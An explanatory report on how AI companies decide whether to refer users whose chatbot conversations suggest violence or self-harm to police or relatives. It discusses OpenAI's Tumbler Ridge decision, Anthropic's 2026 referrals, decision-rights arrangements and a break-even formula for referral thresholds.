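# Who inside an AI company should hold authority to escalate individual user risks

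## What is decided when a user's conversation looks dangerous

Companies that offer AI chatbots use software to flag conversations that suggest a user has broken the rules or may hurt someone. Staff read some of the flagged conversations and, in a few cases, must decide whether to close the account, warn a relative or tell the police. When a company tells the police or another state authority about a user without being asked, this is called a referral. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

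Somebody made each of those decisions for the company. It could have been the employee who first opened the conversation, a specialist on call, a board drawn from several departments, a lawyer or an executive. Who decides affects how quickly police learn of a real threat and how often the company reports harmless users to them, and it determines who is accountable for a mistake.

### From flag to referral

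OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) outlines the company's stages of review. To see how they work, suppose that a man has lost his job and spends two weeks using ChatGPT to draft complaints about his former supervisor. The drafts grow angrier. One evening he asks when the staff car park empties, and an hour later he types that the supervisor will not live to enjoy the promotion.

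Software detects this first. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files against known forbidden ones. OpenAI has noted that some risks emerge only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. The question about the car park would mean little by itself, so a good flag depends on the system connecting it with the threat.

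Next, a trained first reviewer opens the conversation in a secure system with limited access to user information. The reviewer reads the flagged passage, the surrounding conversation and the man's behaviour over time, then considers whether he has broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether he might act on what he wrote. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, made a similar distinction in a letter to the Canadian government, writing that human review had to determine whether a user broke policy and also whether the account warranted a referral. The answers can differ, since a man who wants help wording a threat purely to frighten his supervisor has broken the rules even if he would never carry it out.

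The first reviewer can dismiss the flag, treat the conversation as a violation, or escalate it to someone in the company with more authority or expertise. At OpenAI, a limited subset of cases goes to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall level of risk against "structured criteria". The post does not list these criteria, but the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a body for people who do this kind of work, has published typical ones. Its *Law Enforcement Referral* names the threat's credibility, proximity and specificity, whether anyone can act on it, and its potential for public attention. Investigators also gather data about the user with internal tools and check what else the user has written.

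The invented case meets only some of those measures. The man has a specific target and has asked about a specific place. He has not mentioned a weapon or a date, and people who have just lost their jobs say violent things they do not mean. OpenAI brings in mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases, and this would probably be one. The case can be dismissed, or it can lead to a ban, a referral, or both. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

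This description is OpenAI's own, and it gives no figures for how many cases reach each stage. It also doesn't identify who decides to contact the police, stating only that "we notify law enforcement". An earlier OpenAI post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), was more specific about bans, describing a small team of reviewers "authorized to take action, including banning accounts". On referrals to police, it said only that reviewers determine whether a threat is imminent and that "we may refer it", without specifying who makes that decision.

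### What the company can do, and what it can undo

The mildest response needs no human decision. ChatGPT shows a user in distress the number of a local crisis line and suggests contacting a professional or someone close to them. If the system is wrong about the distress, the user can ignore the message, and no one has to correct anything afterward.

OpenAI added two further automatic measures in the autumn of 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The pause expires without anyone having to reverse it.

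When OpenAI bans a user, it aims to disable the account at once, close the user's other accounts and stop new ones from opening. The user can appeal, and under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* a successful appeal reverses the ban. A mistaken ban therefore leaves the user without the service for some days or weeks, and the company can repair most of the damage by itself.

Alerts to relatives are harder to reverse, because a parent who has read one already knows what it said. OpenAI keeps them narrow. It may alert a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager if reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or if it has permanently closed the teenager's account over violence. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and includes no transcript. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check every alert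 about self-harm or disordered eating before it goes out, while alerts about violence "may follow a different review process".

Adults can name a trusted contact, a friend or relative who agrees in advance to receive a warning. Before any human reads the conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that a warning is possible. A small trained team then reviews the conversation, with a target time of under one hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* limits these warnings to suicide. Neither kind of alert would help in the invented case, because the man is an adult and the person in danger is someone else. The remaining choices are to dismiss him, ban him or refer him.

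A referral to the police is the hardest of these actions to undo. According to TSPA, it generally contains a statement of the matter, user names, internet addresses, copies of the threatening content and the times of posting, so that police can find the person. A company that changes its mind can call again, but the police keep the information, and the company can't control what officers do with it, which may range from visiting the person within the hour to filing the report unread.

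How easily an action can be reversed is a rough guide to how much authority it needs. If a junior reviewer wrongly bans a user, a colleague can review the same conversation on appeal and lift the ban. A wrong referral can't be undone this way, which suggests that more senior staff should decide on referrals. But failing to refer can be just as irreversible. If the man attacks his supervisor before anyone refers him, a later referral can't undo the harm.

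### Why a ban does not settle the matter

Banning the man stops ChatGPT from helping him, which is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't change his anger or what he knows about the car park. A tired reviewer can still feel that the ban ends the case.

A ban also stops the company from seeing what he writes next. Until then, each new message could raise or lower the estimate of risk, since he might buy a weapon, or he might find a new job and drop the subject. Afterwards the company may still hold the old conversations, but it learns nothing new unless he comes back under another name and the company notices. Companies do not always notice. O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI found a second account belonging to the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, only after the authorities had released the attacker's name. A banned user could also move to a rival's chatbot, where reviewers would know nothing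 of his history.

Leaving the account open to watch the user would mean continuing to serve someone the company's own staff think may be planning an attack, and few companies would want to defend that later. A better approach is to decide about referral at the same time as the ban. When a reviewer bans a user for violence, the evidence about that user is about as complete as it will ever be, and nothing is likely to arrive later that prompts a second look. If a company lets first reviewers ban alone and doesn't require a referral decision at that moment, it has in practice let them decide against referral too. TSPA also advises that action on the platform should supplement a referral and never replace it.

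### Five rights over a decision

"Who decides?" is too coarse a question for a case that passes through several hands. Management consultants have a finer vocabulary. Three partners at Bain & Company explained the firm's version in Forbes, and Ciccarone, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *The RAPID Decision-Making Tool for Nonprofits*, adapted it for charities. Neither text reports a test of whether the scheme improves decisions, so it serves here as a set of definitions. Adapted to user risk, it yields five decision rights:

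- To **recommend** is to gather the facts and propose an action. Ciccarone and colleagues reckon that most of the work happens here.
- To **decide** is to commit the company to an action.
- To **block** is to hold a required sign-off, so that the action cannot go ahead without it.
- To **be consulted** is to give advice before the decision, which the decider may reject.
- To **be informed** is to learn of the decision once somebody has made it.

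People most easily confuse blocking with consultation. A lawyer may believe the role is advisory while the team waits for the lawyer's approval before acting, which gives the lawyer a power to block that nobody granted. Similarly, in the view of Ciccarone and colleagues, an executive who delegates a decision but keeps a veto in reserve has not delegated it at all.

Four arrangements for referrals recur in the debate. Under the first, an **on-call specialist**, a named and trained person on a rota, can decide a case alone at any hour. A **case review board** is a standing group from several disciplines that decides hard cases together. **Legal sign-off** is a rule that a company lawyer must approve a referral before anyone makes it. With **executive approval**, the decision belongs to a senior manager outside the review team. The same people can work at the company in all four, holding different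 rights:

| | On-call specialist | Case review board | Legal sign-off | Executive approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | recommends | is consulted | recommends | is consulted |
| Specialist | decides | recommends | decides | recommends |
| Board | is informed | decides | is informed | is consulted |
| Lawyer | is consulted | is consulted | can block | is consulted |
| Executive | is informed | is informed | is informed | decides |

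A real company may mix these arrangements, for instance by letting the specialist decide urgent cases and sending the rest to the board. Even small differences between them can matter. Legal sign-off differs from the on-call arrangement in only one cell of the table, but that difference means a referral at three in the morning needs two people awake instead of one.

Accountability also differs between individuals and boards. The Bain partners writing in Forbes want one person to hold each decision and answer for it. A board cannot offer accountability in the same way. Ciccarone and colleagues accept that groups sometimes decide, provided they agree beforehand on a method, such as majority vote or consensus with the chair deciding if members cannot agree. Without such a rule, a board can fail to refer someone even if no member voted against the referral.

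### Two kinds of error

A missed case is a user who was planning serious harm and whom the company did not refer to the police, even if it banned the user. A false alarm is a referral of a user who was not going to harm anyone. Both definitions depend on what the user would have done, which nobody at the company knows at the time, so a careful reviewer can follow every rule and still make either error.

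A dangerous conversation can be missed because the software does not flag it, the first reviewer dismisses a flag that deserved escalation, or the investigation ends without a referral. If the software does not flag the conversation, no person sees it, so changing who decides cannot help.

Companies also hear far more about missed cases than about false alarms. A missed case can end in a death and an inquiry that finds the old conversation. A false alarm may end with a police visit and an embarrassed user, which from outside can look exactly like an attack that the visit prevented. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals does not help measure either error because, as Rijo pointed out, the company gave no number of arrests or charges, no earlier quarter for comparison and no count of the conversations from which the referrals came. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from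 early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those numbers.

### Who decides, and where the threshold lies

The referral threshold is the level of risk at which policy requires the company to refer a case to the police. After an attack, people tend to argue about whether the company set the threshold too high. Who applies it is a separate question, because choosing a threshold and choosing who applies it affect errors differently.

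Changing the threshold for referring users reduces either missed cases or false alarms but increases the other, whereas a more accurate decider can reduce both, though the decision may take longer. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 escalated users are truly dangerous, and that a decider refers 6 of them along with 50 harmless users. That makes 4 missed cases and 50 false alarms. If the company lowers the threshold and the same decider now refers 8 dangerous users and 120 harmless ones, missed cases halve but false alarms more than double. If the company instead keeps the old threshold and gives the decision to someone who reads such conversations more accurately, and that person refers 8 dangerous users and 30 harmless ones, both errors fall. Most referrals are still false alarms, 30 out of 38, because dangerous users are so rare.

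In practice, the threshold for escalation and the choice of who applies it are easy to confuse. OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to specify the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them. Flexible criteria require more judgement, so the decision depends more on who makes it. An executive who fears headlines and a reviewer who fears wasting police time could apply different thresholds under the same policy. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned before Tumbler Ridge, under a protocol that combined the looser criteria with advice from mental health and behavioural experts. The looser criteria lower the threshold, and the protocol also gives new people a right to be consulted. O'Leary did not say in the letter which of these changes would have led to a referral.

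## Known decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account is the best-documented case of an AI company deciding whether to refer a user to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 without telling the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people. The other decisions on public record are referrals that Anthropic made in 2026. Neither company has published a full account of any case. The details come from court complaints, police reports, a letter to a minister and press interviews, often with people who had a stake in how the events were reported.

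### What OpenAI did in June 2025

OpenAI and the people suing it agree on most of the sequence of events. The user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's software flagged the account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026, for NPR) reports that one group of plaintiffs says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers then read the conversations, and OpenAI closed the account without making a referral.

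The Journal also reported a debate that O'Leary did not mention in the letter to the Canadian government. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations. Some took the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police.

OpenAI has described the bar for a referral in two slightly different ways. A spokeswoman told the Journal that it required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Someone who is dangerous but hasn't planned anything could meet the spokeswoman's test but not O'Leary's. OpenAI has not published the criteria its reviewers used that month, so an outsider can't tell how strict a test the dozen employees were arguing about.

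After the ban, the user kept talking to ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users had missed. Reviewers never saw what the user wrote in the following months, so the decision in June turned out to be the company's last real chance to refer the user.

On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She killed five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack.

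In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter published by a local newspaper, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, Fortune). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He had already asked for a national threshold at which AI companies must alert the authorities. Such a threshold would establish when companies must refer someone, but each company would still choose who applies it.

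The apology and O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today show that the company now thinks it should have called the police, but not whether anyone broke the rules in force at the time. The attack came eight months after the ban, and a careful reviewer who took the word "imminent" literally might have declined to refer the account. The wrong people may have made the decision, or the right people may have applied a bad threshold. The messages may also have looked less alarming in June 2025 than they do now.

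The messages would help to choose between these explanations, but few people outside OpenAI have been able to read them. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without it, even the label "missed case" is provisional, because the public evidence doesn't establish that this user had begun planning an attack by June 2025.

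### Who made the decision

Even two summaries of the same newspaper report differ on who made the decision. The Decoder describes executive approval, in which staff appealed to senior management and management decided against a referral. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the dozen employees debated the matter and "ultimately decided not to" alert anyone. That is closer to an improvised case review board, since nobody has described a chair, a vote or any other method the group had for reaching a decision. If it had none, the account could have gone unreported by default.

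Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. On 2 September, pupils, teachers, a principal and others who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team overruled the investigators. The global affairs team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. Its head is Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist whom the plaintiffs have not sued.

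British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. The province also says that safety staff recommended contacting the police, but it says Altman and other OpenAI leaders were the ones who refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the September complaints in a statement to NPR. He called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. He also denied that political or public relations considerations play any part in such decisions. The investigations team and the legal department both report to Kwon.

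| | Who recommended a referral | Who decided against it | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints of 2 September | the investigations team | Lehane or someone under Lehane, with Altman's approval | "information and belief" |
| British Columbia | members of the safety team | Altman and other leaders | whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal |
| Kwon, for OpenAI | not stated | not stated, except that it was not Lehane | Kwon's position in the company |

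None of these accounts is strong evidence. One of the complaints, from a seventh-grade teacher, makes the central claim that Lehane or a subordinate made the decision "on information and belief", which means the teacher thinks it is true but has no first-hand knowledge of it. British Columbia's suit relies on people who had already spoken to the Journal, so it doesn't independently confirm the Journal's reporting. Kwon is in a position to know, but speaks for the defendant and oversees the investigators.

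Kwon's denial is also narrower than it first appears. In the statement Bond quoted, Kwon explicitly rejected the claim about Lehane and, more generally, the suggestion of political motives. Kwon did not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral, whether anybody overruled them, or what part Altman played. Even if all of Kwon's specific denials are true, a senior executive could still have turned the investigators down.

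Kwon described the reporting lines as they stood in September 2026, and they may have been different in June 2025. If they were the same, the investigators who might recommend a referral and the lawyers who might object to it had the same boss. A disagreement between them would naturally have gone up to Kwon, although nobody has said that this one did. Kwon also said, in praise of colleagues, that people on these teams know any working day could bring a decision they will never forget. That suggests investigators or lawyers decide at least some cases themselves, but it is thin evidence of who has the authority to decide.

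According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI used executive approval, in which trained staff made a recommendation and an executive decided. Kwon's version is consistent with several arrangements, including a specialist's decision, a lawyer's refusal to sign off, or a decision by Kwon. The difference matters a lot for accountability. If an executive overruled the investigators, the company had the right expertise and ignored it. If the investigators decided that the user's account fell below the bar, removing executives from the process would not have changed the outcome.

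Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are people who profit from them. His complaint applies to both versions of the story, because a chief strategy officer also has commercial duties. Having Kwon in Lehane's place would not by itself make the investigators independent of the business.

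The public record also doesn't show whether the investigators agreed among themselves or only some wanted to call the police, whether a lawyer had to approve a referral, or whether anyone wrote down the reasons for refusing. No one knows what the RCMP would have done with the information either. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Canadian Press). For a call to do so, officers would have had to act effectively on descriptions of gun violence from a user who attacked nobody for another eight months. They might have, but the claim is about the police as much as about OpenAI.

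### The meeting in the summer of 2025

The June decision was part of a wider argument inside OpenAI. Employees objected internally that the company was not alerting the police when users described plans for real violence, Wells reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2026 (*OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*). At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff from several departments argued over a set of such cases, and the company's lawyers stressed users' privacy.

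Of the four arrangements, this looks most like a case review board, because people from different disciplines discussed hard cases together. But companies also discuss batches of cases to work out policy, which doesn't require the power to decide any of them. A real board would need that power and a way to meet quickly about urgent cases.

It is also unclear whether the lawyers only advised the others or could block a referral. An investigator may drop a case after a lawyer warns about privacy, even if no one formally refuses it.

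The lawyers also had a reasonable point. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer users to the police, many readers objected, and Futurism described some of their reasons. Armed officers without de-escalation training can make a mental health crisis worse. Someone could also impersonate another person, type violent threats into ChatGPT and cause the police to raid that person's home. Staff who push for more referrals have to consider both dangers, and a privacy lawyer may be the person most likely to raise them.

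The Journal's report probably overrepresents employees who think OpenAI ignored a danger, because they have a strong reason to speak to a reporter. Colleagues who thought the same cases were harmless, and who may have been right about most of them, have much less reason to.

### Anthropic and the woman in Florida

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the following night, she wrote that she had a new gun. These times come from *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that draws on press accounts of the arrest report.

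Anthropic reported her, and deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September under a state law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The charge is a second-degree felony, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November.

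In the arrest report, investigators briefly described what happened inside Anthropic. They wrote that the platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that these messages were so severe that they went to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. If this account is taken literally, the reviewers made the decision themselves. That would put the case closest to the on-call specialist arrangement, or to an even simpler one in which whoever reads the conversation may call the police.

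The investigators, however, were describing Anthropic from outside. They would have known who contacted them, but could easily not have known whether a lawyer or manager approved the call first. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case when Constantin wrote about it.

About twenty hours passed between the threat and the message about the gun, so Anthropic had apparently not closed the account. If it had, the reviewers would never have seen the second message, which made the first far more worrying. The woman was facing a charge by the Wednesday, so Anthropic must have contacted the police within about four days of the first message. Nobody has published when a reviewer opened the conversation, so it's impossible to say how much of that time Anthropic took and how much the deputies took.

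The criminal case won't show whether the referral was a false alarm either. The Florida law covers the threat itself, so a conviction would establish that she made one, but not that she was going to attack the sheriff's office. If she meant it, the arrest may have prevented a shooting. If she was writing as if in a diary, the referral was a false alarm for the purpose of comparing decision-makers, even if a court finds her guilty.

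Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, use this case and Tumbler Ridge to illustrate the two sides of a dilemma. A company that stays silent may fail to prevent an attack, but reporting may lead to a criminal investigation of someone who only wrote threatening words. Three evaluators examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies and found that no company disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral or whether it tells users about one afterwards. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". As Brinsa pointed out, Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who does it or how fast.

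### When the threat is against Anthropic

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. An Anthropic spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, "This is our safeguards process working as intended." The man later told the Standard that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

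If so, the intended process took more than three and a half days to report a threat to shoot a named person with a named weapon. The software may have flagged the message late, or the people who decide may not have worked that weekend. The Standard's reporting doesn't show which step caused the delay. A specialist on call at all hours should have been able to deal with the message on Friday night if the flag had reached them.

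Anthropic reported threats against its executives and staff to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which retells the Standard's review of police records. In five of those cases, the user made the threat in a conversation with Claude or with customer support. Each time, Anthropic gave the police identifying details, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses.

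The police records are unusually useful because officers noted what Anthropic's employees thought. In June, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and told the police that the threat was credible, but noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said that the company "did what it was supposed to do" and that he still uses Claude. Anthropic had referred him to the police but left his account open, whereas in June 2025 OpenAI closed a user's account without referring the user to the police.

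In the other two cases, the employees were more doubtful. On 29 July, a user told Claude they would bomb Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a crisis line and the emergency number, and Anthropic filed a police report the next day. The analyst who spoke to the police did not think the threat was credible because no attack had taken place, and added that the offices were closed that week. After the August threat against Amodei, the employee who dealt with the police said he was not worried about his own safety, but that the company takes threats seriously and wanted a record of the incident.

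An employee who reports a threat he doubts is probably acting on someone else's decision. He may be following a standing rule that Anthropic reports every threat against its staff, or passing on a decision made by someone senior. Such a rule fits none of the four arrangements well. Whoever wrote it would have made the decision, perhaps months earlier and without any particular user in mind. Under the rule, the company would miss few threats against itself, but it would also raise false alarms that its own analysts could predict.

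It's also unclear which department is in charge. The spokesperson credited a "safeguards process", which sounds like the team that reviews conversations for rule-breaking, but the employees who spoke to the San Francisco police were security staff. According to Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing in the Prospect, Anthropic has told the Journal that it follows worrying individuals through a "person-of-interest process". Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people the company reported. A corporate security team exists to protect the company's people, and it may well judge a threat against Amodei differently from a threat against a stranger in Florida. The rules on conflicts of interest should cover whether such a team steps aside when its employer is the target.

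Anthropic has not been consistent about what it gives the police. After the August threat, it told officers that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams, but it would not show them his messages, citing internal policy, Boguslaw reported. Officers who have only a company's paraphrase must rely on the judgement of whoever made the call, so that person's competence matters more. By contrast, the police report on the July bomb threat quotes the user's own words. In another case, Anthropic gave the FBI messages and user data about a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters. Police there visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

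OpenAI did not call the police about a user whom some of its staff thought was dangerous, whereas Anthropic called them about a user whom some of its staff thought was probably harmless. The cases differ in too many ways to show that Anthropic has the more cautious process. Anthropic made its referrals after the Tumbler Ridge attack, when every AI company had seen what could happen when a company stayed silent, and most of the referrals concerned threats to its own people. Anthropic also had reason to be nervous that summer. Brinsa noted that days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

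The way these cases became public distorts the comparison further. The public learned of OpenAI's decision because the user later killed people, and of the Florida referral because deputies made an arrest. The San Francisco cases came from one police department's files. In early October the technology site Tom's Hardware, as quoted on Slashdot, counted the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August, and the San Francisco records have since revealed the cases from June and July. Outsiders have examined almost none of OpenAI's referrals. If a reviewer at either company read an alarming conversation, decided not to call the police and turned out to be right, no police file or lawsuit would record it.

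## Sorting cases, setting the threshold and letting reviewers escalate

A threat against a supervisor, a teenager's talk of suicide and an uploaded image of child abuse can all trigger flags. Each needs a different kind of judgement, and different people outside the company may need to hear about it. A company therefore has to sort its flags before it assigns the authority to decide them.

| Kind of risk | Who outside OpenAI may hear of it | What somebody must judge | Who approves it at OpenAI |
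|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to others | police; also a linked parent, if OpenAI closes a teenager's account | whether the user may attack someone | not disclosed |
| Self-harm by a teenager | a linked parent | whether the teenager is in acute distress | trained reviewers |
| Self-harm by an adult | a trusted contact, if the user has named one | whether the concern is serious | a small trained team |
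| Child sexual abuse material | a national clearing house, which passes reports to police | whether the material is illegal | the law requires the report |

Cases of child sexual abuse material require the least judgement. American companies must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews the reports and sends them to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, although OpenAI notes that several can concern the same user or image. A trained reviewer can handle these cases without a specialist or an executive, because recognising what an image shows is much easier than predicting what a person will do. OpenAI also reports "child endangerment", which can take more judgement. If a user describes a plan to abuse a particular child that evening, staff should also treat it as a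 danger to others, because NCMEC has to process a report before police see it.

### Who approves a self-harm alert

Self-harm comes up far more often. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Spending ten minutes on each person would require more than 4,000 full-time employees. Software therefore has to handle most of these conversations alone, mainly by showing a crisis line, and staff get involved when the company is considering telling someone else.

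OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to alert a teenager's linked parent. Parents can opt out of the alerts (Jackson, *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, 2025). At the launch in September 2025, alerts were likely to arrive hours after the conversation (MindSite News, *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*). OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be mistaken and said it would rather alert a parent unnecessarily than miss an emergency (HLTH, 2025).

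An adult's trusted contact must accept the invitation within a week, and either person can end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI said at launch that the warning gives only the general reason for concern, without chat details, and asks the contact to check in. Reviewers have no one to warn if the user hasn't set up the feature, and NPR pointed out that someone in crisis may struggle to do so.

Meta began similar alerts in July 2026 for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. Software picks out worrying conversations with the company's chatbot, Meta AI, and staff read each one before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, staff alert the parent anyway, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*. Meta said it reviews conversations manually while it is still improving its detection, so it may drop the review later.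 Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reported that by late October Meta's alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI.

Reviewers approve these alerts at both companies, and neither company describes a manager, lawyer or doctor who must agree to each one. This seems right, because a late alert may be useless and OpenAI's target of under an hour for trusted contacts leaves no time to convene a board. Meta's rule on ambiguous cases also reduces the reviewer's burden, because whoever wrote it has already chosen which error to risk.

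The two companies differ more on calling the authorities. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy. It later began working on an exception for teenagers whose lives are in danger and whose parents it can't reach. Meta already alerts emergency services to Facebook and Instagram posts that suggest a credible risk of suicide. It made over 19,000 such referrals in 2025 and is building the same ability for Meta AI conversations, for adults as well as teenagers. Referring a user to emergency services needs more authority than alerting a parent, since it can bring officers to the user's door. It also requires knowledge of the user's country, because some countries criminalise suicide and self-harm, and TSPA warns that a referral there may put the person at greater risk.

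Some users, like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, are a danger both to themselves and to others. If a teenager writes about suicide and also about hating particular classmates, software may send the conversation to reviewers who consider only whether to alert a parent. The rules for danger to others should apply whenever both risks are present, and any reviewer should be able to move a case that the software sent to the wrong reviewers.

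Before a company alerts a teenager's parents, staff should decide whether to refer the case to the police. Since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026). A parent who gets that message might lock away a gun, or might confront the teenager before the police know anything.

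### OpenAI's old test and its revised one

For cases involving danger to others, the company must then decide how much risk justifies a referral. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer a case that involved an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary later explained the June 2025 decision by saying the case lacked "credible and imminent planning".

A test based on planning lets reviewers look for specific traces, such as a target, a weapon or a date, so two reviewers are likely to reach the same answer and a supervisor can check it afterwards. But the test can miss people who plan elsewhere, because somebody who already owns a gun and knows the building may have no reason to discuss either with a chatbot.

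Under the revised test, reviewers can refer a user who has never mentioned the target, means or timing of an attack. This could change the outcome for the man who lost his job. He mentioned no weapon or date, so under the old test OpenAI would probably have banned him without making a referral. Reviewers can now also consider his two weeks of growing anger and the order in which he asked the question and made the threat, though they might still decide against a referral.

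OpenAI has relaxed its standard of evidence more clearly than its requirement that the danger be imminent. Its April 2026 post still refers to an "imminent and credible" risk, but the company says it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account, which it banned eight months before the attack. Unless the conversations pointed to a much earlier attack, OpenAI's reviewers must now be reading "imminent" loosely. That may well be sensible, because a chatbot company can rarely tell when someone will act. But if "imminent" no longer means "soon", OpenAI would do better to drop the word than to let each reviewer decide how loosely to read it.

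Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI also changed "may refer" to "notify". If staff take the newer wording literally, nobody has discretion once reviewers have found an imminent and credible risk, so a lawyer or executive who then stopped the referral would be breaking the policy.

TSPA is warier of flexible judgement. It advises companies to set the threshold with vetted criteria and training, and not to rely only on groupthink, experience or intuition. It also says that satire, harassing speech and ambiguous speech generally do not count as threats requiring police, but some of the users OpenAI's revised test is meant to catch will have written ambiguous things. A company can partly reconcile the two approaches by listing the facts that count towards a referral, without making any single one compulsory, and requiring the decider to record which were present.

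Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago". If the looser criteria were in force before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, including this one. O'Leary mentions no such review. Whoever lowers a referral threshold should also order a review of recent bans for violence, since those users are the most likely to fall between the old threshold and the new one.

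### A break-even rule

Algebra shows where the threshold should be. Let p be the chance that a user will attack someone if the company does nothing, and H the harm of that attack. Let q be the chance that a referral would prevent the attack, and C the harm done by a false alarm.

If the company refers the user, it prevents an average of pqH in harm. It also runs a risk of 1 − p that the user was harmless, which costs (1 − p)C on average. A referral is worthwhile when the benefit is larger than the cost:

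pqH > (1 − p)C

Collecting the terms in p on the left gives p(C + qH) > C, so the company should refer when

**p > C/(C + qH)**

Suppose a referral averts an attack three times in ten, so q = 0.3, and an attack is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, so H = 1,000C. The right-hand side becomes C/(C + 300C), or 1/301, about 0.33%, so the company should refer the user even if the odds against an attack are almost 300 to 1.

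Among 301 users at exactly that level of risk, on average one is an attacker and 300 are false alarms. Referring an attacker averts the attack only three times in ten, so the company would send police to about 1,000 harmless people for each attack it prevented. That ratio follows from accepting that an attack is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, though many people would hesitate at it.
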